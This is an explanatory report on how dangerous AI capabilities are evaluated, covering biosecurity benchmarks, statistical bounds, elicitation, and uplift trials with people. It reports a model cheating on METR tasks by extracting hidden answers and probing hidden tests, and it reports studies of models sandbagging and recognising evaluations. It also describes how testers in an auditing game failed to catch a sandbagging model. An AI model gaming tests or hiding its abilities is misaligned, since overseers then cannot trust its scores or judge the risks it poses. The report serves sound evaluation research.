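SecureBio has since tested OpenAI's models on this benchmark and three related ones. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on pathogens that especially worry experts, and World-Class Bio covers rare specialist knowledge. The table gives the scores of the pre-release GPT-5.5 from April 2026 and those in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers a model released in June.

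| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's Codex software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% on average | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | All below GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | All below GPT-5.5 | 64.7% | Figure not in the summary |
| World-Class Bio | All below GPT-5.5 except one who answered only two questions | 53.2% | about 68% |

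SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four tests. The Hindustan Times gives a higher range, 55% to 61%, for the latest models on the virology test in May 2026. The two sets of figures may cover different versions of the test, because SecureBio also scores the text-only questions separately.

Saying a model is "better than every expert" is a rough comparison, because experts often answered only some of the questions while models answered all of them. The expert who beat GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio answered only two questions, both in their own field. An attacker might also need an adviser with excellent knowledge of one narrow field, and a broad average doesn't show whether a model has it.

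A model working alone also scores differently from a person using it. Hindustan Times describes a study by Scale AI's research division in which biology novices with language models scored 28% on the virology test, far below the latest models working alone. Some of the gap may be due to differences between the models used. But people can also lose information by asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer, and measuring how much they lose requires trials with people. An inability argument is safer if it uses the higher of the two scores, because a determined attacker could copy the model's answer.

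### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of knowledge relevant to biological risk were saturated. Models mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023, but later models clearly beat the experts and approached perfect scores. The Virology Capabilities Test was not saturated when Epoch AI reported this.

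By that definition the virology test still has room to measure progress between models, because they get nearly half of it wrong. For an inability argument, however, a test stops being useful once models exceed the passing score. A company can't cite a score of 54% as evidence that its model lacks practical virology knowledge when the average expert scored 22%.

Tests in which models use software tools to carry out tasks are also saturating. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on every run of a task that involved programming a laboratory robot. In 2026, SecureBio launched a public dashboard that tracks models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, partly to detect when tests saturate.

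Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder tests. This works well for ranking models, but a test used in an inability argument should be no harder than the harm itself. Suppose the harm requires a skill at level 5 on some scale, and the model passes a test at level 3. The developer can reasonably move to a test at level 4 or 5. If the model passes at level 5 too, it will still fail a test at level 8, but that failure isn't evidence of inability, because the harm doesn't require level 8 skill.

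Some newer tests address a different harm that is harder to cause, which is legitimate if the inability claim changes to match. In one test in OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the model must pick which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Standard prediction software rates all five as promising, so the test measures what the model adds to that software. OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the threshold for concern. It argues that errors compound across the steps of a biological project, so a major change in capability is most likely once the success rate at each step is fairly high.

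This reasoning supports the threshold if the concern is whether a project is likely to succeed, but less well if the concern is uplift, because small gains multiply across steps. A model that raised the chance of success on each of five independent steps from 20% to 45% would stay below OpenAI's threshold on every step, yet make the whole project about 58 times as likely to succeed.

Other recent tests have no threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exercise by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes, with no human steering after the start. OpenAI writes that it does not yet have "an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift on this test. Evaluators can learn a lot from such a test, but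 they cannot say what would count as failing it. If the developer chooses the threshold after seeing the score, it can choose one that the model did not reach.

The same system card describes a test that the model did fail. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that didn't refuse requests to look for ideas about biological threats. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, and concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. This supports the claim that the model can't give an amateur new ideas for weapons, but not the broader claim that it can't help an amateur cause harm, because an attacker can choose a known agent. The exercise also involved only two experts, as Turner quotes it.

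### What zero successes can show

Even when the tasks and the passing score are right, the model has to attempt the tasks often enough. Suppose evaluators run a model 60 times and it never succeeds. As with a control group that has no successes, the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 straight failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

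(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs, which here gives 5%.

An attacker may get more than one try. At a success rate of 4.9%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.951¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The 60 failures therefore don't rule out a model that would almost certainly succeed at least once for an attacker who tries 100 times.

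To keep the chance of any success in 100 tries down to 5%, p must be no higher than about 0.051%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 straight failures, or about 58 for each try the attacker makes. A test of 60 runs is therefore just enough to cover an attacker who tries once.

| Attacker's tries | Straight failures needed to hold the chance of any success to 5% |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 59 |
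| 10 | about 585 |
| 100 | about 5,840 |
| 1,000 | about 58,400 |

Few evaluators will run a long task thousands of times, but the bound is a worst case, not an estimate. A model that never got past the first step in 60 runs is probably much less capable than one that nearly finished every time, although both have zero successes. Evaluators who record partial progress can make a stronger argument than the number of successes alone allows, and begin to estimate the margin of safety.

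How many tries matter also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. This is often easy with software, because an exploit either works or fails and a program can check thousands of attempts overnight. Someone who asks for advice about a laboratory experiment has no such check. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, points out in Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. If 99 of 100 answers are wrong and each takes weeks to test, the attacker has time for only a few tries. Assuming a hundred tries is therefore low for many cyberattacks but probably high for laboratory work.

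### Repeated runs of the same task

The calculation above treats the 60 runs as independent. Evaluators often get such a number by running a model several times on each of a few tasks, for example five attempts at each of 12. If the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the four extra attempts add no information. The evaluators then have only 12 independent results, and the bound rises to

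p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

Here p is the share of tasks of this kind that the model can do. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a task that the model can't do, but can look for another target. If the model could do 22% of such tasks, an attacker who tried ten different ones would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one that the model could do.

Real models fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times.

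For an intermediate case, suppose a model succeeds half the time on some tasks and never on the others. The chance that it fails five times in a row on a task of the first kind is 1 in 32. With no successes on 12 tasks, the upper bound on the share of tasks that the model can sometimes do is about 23%. The bound on its average success rate is therefore about 11%, which is still more than twice the figure for independent runs.

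A developer limited to 60 runs can usually get a tighter bound from 60 different tasks than from 12 tasks run five times each. Repeating a task makes it easier to detect a low success rate. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, one run has a 10% chance of showing a success, and five runs have about a 41% chance of showing at least one. But using 60 different tasks helps only if they resemble the tasks an attacker would face, and puzzles written by the same author may all depend on the same trick.

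The same problem affects the error ranges on ordinary test scores. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score on the virology test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after at least ten runs. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the choice of these 322 questions over others equally hard would alone give a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The narrower range presumably describes how much the score varied when the model answered the same questions again, so it shows that the score is repeatable but understates the uncertainty about the model's knowledge of virology as a whole. Evaluators should use the wider range when a score is close to the threshold.

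### How scoring rules change the verdict

Evaluators also have to decide how often a model must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. In METR's GPT-5 example, the agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, and at least once for about two thirds. The first figure is useful to a company that wants to sell a reliable product, but an inability argument should normally use the second, because an attacker who can check the result needs only one success.

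Evaluators also have to choose how to score refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate the model's ability, while leaving them out bases the score on a small and possibly unrepresentative group of questions. Testing a helpful-only version, which does not refuse, avoids the problem. On one biosecurity task, SecureBio found that the safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new high score.

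A model may refuse a request and still provide the answer. On one set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. Evaluators who score only the opening sentence would record such a response as a refusal, even though the user got useful help.

Cheating poses an even harder problem, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long METR estimates the task takes human experts, not how long it takes the model. To find the time horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on METR's software tasks from their length.

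METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

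| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit under the first rule and exceed it under the other two, even though the model and its outputs are the same in all three rows.

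Counting cheating as failure is a poor rule for an inability argument, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. The rule makes sense when the aim is to measure how much legitimate work a model can do. In a cyber evaluation, the shortcut may itself be the dangerous skill, since finding a flaw in the test environment and extracting protected information is close to what an attacker would want. Evaluators can get better evidence by closing the loophole and running the task again. Until they do, the cautious course is to treat the result as unknown and check whether the inability claim would still hold if the attempts were counted as successes.

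METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, and an inability argument has to rule out that this model is unusually capable. Clear failure on a set of tasks would have been stronger evidence.

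METR had few such tasks available. METR (2026) released the current version of its task suite in January with 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It acknowledged at the time that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Discarding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the second interval is over a year of continuous work.

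An upper limit on a model's ability has to come from tasks that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how hard this limit was to estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest problems in METR's task suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so an inability argument with a 20-hour threshold couldn't use the suite to show that a strong model fell below it.

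Human completion time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differed in difficulty for the AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose almost as METR's method assumes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that claims its model is "ten times below the threshold" should check where on the scale that factor of ten lies.

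METR has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. These failures could support a claim that current models can't fully automate AI research, if that research requires this kind of judgement. They would provide little support for a claim about cyberattacks, because a program can often check whether an attempt has worked.

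## Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. If testers do it badly, the model scores below its real ability, which evaluators call under-elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. A developer who skips elicitation may therefore measure much less capability than an attacker could get from the model.

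Goemans and colleagues distinguish prosaic under-elicitation, where the testers haven't tried hard enough, from sandbagging, where the model deliberately does worse than it could. Evaluators have to deal with the prosaic problem in every evaluation, and most of the usual procedure addresses it.

### From the first run to the reported score

Testers start with a helpful-only version of the model, so that they don't mistake refusals for inability. This deals only with open refusals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) took models that secretly underperformed and trained them to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tests got worse. They also warn that training against open refusals could teach a model to underperform secretly instead. Testers should therefore check that the helpful-only version does as well as the ordinary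 one on harmless tasks and, if several versions exist, use whichever scores highest.

Testers then split the tasks into a development set and a test set. They can try any number of prompts and tools on the development set, but they keep the test set for the final score. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time whatever the prompt, and testers try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks. The best prompt will score roughly 30% by luck. Overstating the model's ability is the safer error, but the score no longer measures how the model would do on a new task. Tuning can also make the model worse at tasks unlike those in the development set. If the test score is much lower than the development score, testers should also run a less specialised setup on the test set.

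Most of the work on the development set is improving the prompts, tools and scaffold. The AI Security Institute prompts models to plan or break a task into parts. It also gives them a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, and has several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Its protocol calls for a baseline and a pilot study, so researchers can tell how much each change helped. They also record the changes that didn't help, so colleagues don't try them again.

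Testers also allow the model more attempts and a larger token budget, which is the limit on how much text it can read and write during a task. The score at the largest budget is a ceiling only if scores have levelled off as the budget grows. If a model scores 10%, 18% and 25% as the budget doubles twice, these results are no reason to think that 25% is its limit.

Testers next fine-tune the model on correct demonstrations of the task. They then read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did in each run, to find out why it failed.

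Some failures have little to do with the skill being tested. The scaffold may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have submitted an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. A small fix would remove such failures on almost any task, and evaluators call them spurious. A failure is more likely to reflect a real limit if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and nobody can see an easy remedy. Other failures are harder to classify. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but could cause mistakes on others.

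METR's *autonomy evals guide*, an early working draft on testing how well models act on their own, recommends correcting easily fixable failures even during the final test. Testers can fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 100 test runs, and 20 of its failures were spurious. Its score is 12% but could be as high as 32%. If the passing score is 25%, the model falls short only if fewer than 13 of those 20 runs succeed after the fixes.

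METR acknowledges that this method can err in both directions. Testers overestimate the model if they treat a real limit as spurious, and underestimate it if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. A developer who wants to release a model also has an incentive to classify its failures as real, so someone outside the company should read the transcripts. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests that something is wrong with the setup.

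Goemans and colleagues say testers should keep trying to improve the model's performance until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, testers should know of no method that would predictably produce a large improvement. METR couldn't reach that point in the roughly ten days it had with OpenAI's o1 model. Small changes to the scaffold were still producing substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR hopes that a small team experienced in such evaluations could complete its procedure within a month.

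The final report should list the prompts, tools, budgets and training runs that testers tried, the time they spent, and the access they had. An outside tester who can only send prompts to the released model can't do several of these steps. Readers need these details to judge how likely outsiders are to beat the developer's published score later, as has sometimes happened.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

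The amount of elicitation needed depends on which attackers the claim covers. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for claims about unsophisticated attackers but ask for state-of-the-art elicitation for claims about sophisticated ones. The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. An attacker who knows little biology may write poor prompts and fail to recognise a good answer, and one without much computing power can't run many copies of a model at once.

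Testers should limit themselves to what a novice could obtain and use, which may be much more than a novice could build. For example, a novice can download a scaffold that an expert has published, or an open-weight model that an expert has retrained.

Testers face the opposite problem with a state, which may have resources that testers lack. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on better demonstrations can improve a model's performance, so a state with such a database could get a higher score than the testers did. Testers can follow public leaderboards and code repositories to keep up with new techniques, but states and criminals have reasons to keep theirs secret. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds conservatively enough that a somewhat better score in the real world wouldn't be dangerous. A developer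 could also exclude states from its claim, as long as it says so.

### Why testers trust fine-tuning most

Prompting requires testers to guess which words will bring out a skill, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself to make correct answers more likely. If a model still fails after training on good demonstrations, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least in the way the demonstrations show.

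To test this reasoning, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the score with the password as the target.

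On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. Training on one subject often restored skills in other subjects, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Clymer and colleagues identified four ways this kind of training can miss a skill, and experiments with hidden skills give some idea of how serious each is.

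The model's best way of doing the task may differ from the one in the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues found this when they asked models to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Training on reference explanations left the locked model well short of its score with the password. Training on explanations from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate closed almost all the gap. A real-world tester has no such examples, because nobody knows in advance which approach suits the model.

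Fine-tuning meant to draw out a model's best performance can fail on any given run. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave models an incentive to answer incorrectly and then fine-tuned them on correct answers. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B averaged about 64% over five training runs, with a reported spread of ±19 percentage points. A tester who trained it only once could have got a much lower score and concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. Testers should therefore repeat the training and keep the best result.

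The demonstrations may also be too few, too narrow or too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to recover most of the performance on multiple-choice questions, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. When they used demonstrations from a weaker model, which were often wrong, performance stayed below the target however many they used. In its 2024 tests of Claude 3, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that if the earlier model did the tasks badly, Claude 3's failure after such training is weaker evidence of inability.

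An expert's demonstration may no longer represent the best that the model could do. This is a growing problem in biology, where SecureBio has already found models that outscore every human expert on its tests.

Reinforcement learning can help when testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden skill in coding and in criticising code when the locked model's first attempts were good enough. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution that could be rewarded.

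Finally, a very capable model might resist training in order to keep a skill hidden. Goemans and colleagues think that a model would need a sudden, large jump in capability to do this, and suggest looking for one by tracking how capabilities grow across a family of models. The password experiments provide little evidence either way. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that training can overwrite, and it may be much easier to unlock than a model with its own reason to hide a skill. In a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models that had learned the rule from the start of their training, though these models also eventually revealed the skill.

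### When prompting does better

Results from Niyigaba and colleagues complicate the case for fine-tuning. The researchers compared fine-tuning with two forms of prompting: prefill, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer, and prompts that include five worked examples. They tested models with an incentive to answer wrongly, as well as versions of the open-weight model Mistral from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. Some of the Mistral versions were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that their training disrupts the internal processing behind the hidden skill.

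The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The fine-tuning column uses LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters.

| How the skill was hidden | Model | Prefill | Five examples | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive in the prompt | Mistral-24B | 31 | 16 | 65 |
| Incentive in the prompt | Qwen3-32B | 68 | 73 | 57 |
| Incentive in the prompt | GPT-OSS-20B | 42 | 51 | 60 |
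| Incentive in the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 20 | 74 |
| Password | Mistral-base | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Password | Mistral-instruct | 50 | 51 | 21 |
| Circuit-breaking | Mistral-base | 61 | 27 | 55 |
| Circuit-breaking | Mistral-instruct | 25 | 28 | 34 |

Fine-tuning did best in only four of the eight rows, and it did badly on password-locked models, where Greenblatt and colleagues had found it very effective. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues report results with as few as four and sixteen. A tester who relied on LoRA alone would have scored the password-locked Mistral-instruct at 21%, although five worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 51%.

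Prompting was just as inconsistent. Including five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. One model's result did not predict the other's, so for an inability argument it makes sense to try both methods, alone and together, and report the highest score.

Niyigaba and colleagues also propose their own method. They compare the activity of a model's attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the text) when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms. In all four models, groups of heads that normally worked together became less closely linked during underperformance. Switching off the heads with the largest changes recovered some of the hidden skill and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Training only those heads raised both password-locked models to about 52%,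 compared with 28% and 18% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. Prompting still did better on one of the two.

### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Researchers made the models in these experiments underperform. Sandbagging could also arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only suppresses it. A developer could also train a model to sandbag in order to mislead auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen concealing its cars' emissions. Or a model might underperform for its own reasons, such as to avoid restrictions.

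In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of strategic sandbagging. By December 2025, Taylor and colleagues could cite studies in which such models recognised evaluations, behaved differently in them and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems. Awareness of a test isn't evidence of sandbagging on its own, since a model may recognise a test and still do its best. But it weakens the assumption that the model will perform in use as it did in the test, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

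Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest to find out whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest. A second team of three or four people had to work out which were which.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were confident that only Cedar should be deployed. Prompting misled them because it improved Cedar's performance less than that of some honest models.

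The testers also drew wrong conclusions from transcripts. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's because its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. An AI tool they used to read transcripts flagged an honest model as sandbagging, partly because its score of 49.9% seemed suspiciously close to half. Another honest model was a small model made to look bigger, so the testers expected too much of it and took its repeated errors as a sign that it was hiding its ability.

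These results matter because developers now rely on transcripts to check for sandbagging, as Anthropic did when it reviewed 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no sign of sandbagging, the 95% upper bound on the share that contain a recognisable sign is about 0.3%. That is useful evidence against frequent, obvious sandbagging. But if only 20 of the transcripts concern biological weapons, the bound for that subject is about 14%. And if the signs are as hard to recognise as Cedar's were, even a much larger sample wouldn't help.

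Reviewing more transcripts helps to find rare behaviour that a reader would recognise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) reports early results from this work at an organisation whose evaluations produce thousands of transcripts. At that scale, people need to choose which transcripts to read closely using software, which can make mistakes like those in the contest.

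Tools that read a model's internal activity did somewhat better. Taylor and colleagues had trained simple detectors, called probes, to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes correctly detected deception in Cedar on many tests. But they also raised false alarms when models used harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the warning about Cedar.

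In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the testers classified it correctly. They ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges, the only tests on which Oak underperformed, and ended with two correct classifications out of five. A later check found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. Demonstrations from other tests barely changed Oak's hacking score, so uncovering a hidden skill may require a demonstration of that particular skill.

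The training sometimes also improved honest models, by 10 percentage points in one case. That made it hard for the testers to tell which models were sandbagging, but it is much less of a problem for an inability argument, because a developer doesn't need to know why a score rose. If one demonstration is enough to make a model pass, an attacker who can train the model can make it pass too, whether the model was hiding the skill or learned it from the demonstration.

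The exception is a gain that comes from memorising the test. After training on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won nearly every time, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Testers can rule this out by using different tasks for training and final scoring.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the tested task to remove any sandbagging, even though they can't yet detect it reliably. Their evidence comes from two sandbagging models, both built from the same version of Llama, on tests with clear correct answers. They caution that sandbagging may be harder to find on open-ended tasks, so a developer claiming that its model can't plan a long laboratory project can't assume that training on one demonstration would be enough to remove sandbagging.

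## Testing uplift with people

Elicitation shows how well a model performs when skilled testers use it. Most claims about misuse concern a different user, such as an undergraduate with no expert to ask. An uplift trial tests these claims directly by comparing what people achieve with the model to what similar people achieve with only the baseline tools.

### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the claim, then randomly assign some of them to use the model. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might pick the model, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of motivation. Random assignment spreads talent and diligence roughly evenly between groups, but in a group of five or ten people, one gifted participant can still change the result.

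Graders shouldn't know which group produced the work, because someone who expects AI to help may give its users higher marks. Researchers should also choose the main outcome before the trial starts. A long trial allows dozens of comparisons, and an author who picks one afterwards can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial so far in a physical biology laboratory, which followed all three rules. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants marked their samples with secret codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before the assessors saw them. The researchers registered the main outcome before participants began work. They lowered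 the passing mark for one task after the trial ended, but they still didn't know then who had used a model.

An automated test can show that a model is able to write correct laboratory instructions. A trial with novices shows whether they think to ask for the instructions, notice when they are wrong and manage to carry them out. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone on the same tasks. If the model alone outscores the people using it, a more skilled user could get more help from it than they did.

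Trials leave out much of what makes an attacker dangerous. Paid volunteers have less reason to persist than someone who wants to cause harm. Participants in the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and couldn't study at home or contact anyone for help, whereas an attacker might spend years on a project and recruit a team. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to acquire. Their success rate therefore doesn't estimate an attacker's chance of success. The difference between the groups is more informative, but it still wouldn't show the uplift from a model that helped mainly with getting equipment.

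Trials are also slow. Hindustan Times counts four new frontier models with better biological capabilities in the six months Hong and colleagues took to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. This works only if benchmark scores have a stable relationship to uplift, and laboratory results give reason to doubt that they do.

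### From attack plans to laboratory work

The first large trials, published in early 2024, tested planning and the search for information. In RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious groups planning an attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested people working individually. In 2025, Anthropic ran a planning trial for its model Claude Opus 4.

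Later researchers looked for effects on practical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) described a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) returned to attack plans with a much larger sample. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

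| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND | Models of summer 2023 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in the plans' viability (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, including a research version | 100 people | Find information needed for a biological threat | "At most a mild uplift", not significant after correction |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's |
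| Romero-Severson and colleagues | OpenAI's o1 | 10 people | Make bacteria produce a harmless protein | 3 of 5 with the model succeeded at the first attempt, 1 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several, up to mid-2025 | 57 people | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Several from mid-2025 | 153 people | Three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 with models succeeded, 5 of 76 without |
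| Gupta and colleagues | One pre-release Amazon model | 527 people | Plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Material uplift only in the radiological domain |

The p-value for RAND and the ratios for Anthropic come from Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier trials.

A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one RAND observed would arise about 64% of the time. RAND therefore had no evidence of uplift, but a study of 15 teams was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. RAND's final report concluded that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk", and the word "measurably" is important because the study could have missed a real effect. The models it tested are also now three years old.

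OpenAI's sample was larger. The Decoder reports that half the participants were PhD biologists with laboratory experience and half were students who had taken at least one biology course. OpenAI made many comparisons, so it applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a result would need a p-value below 0.5% to count as significant. Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected to the correction because it changed which results were significant.

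The critics had a good point. The correction makes researchers less likely to report an effect that isn't there, but in a safety test, missing a real effect is usually worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend lenient corrections and publishing the uncorrected p-values alongside the corrected ones.

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft their plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 was one reason Anthropic decided it could not rule out dangerous help to novices. Of the seven developers in the institute's comparison, only Anthropic had run such a trial.

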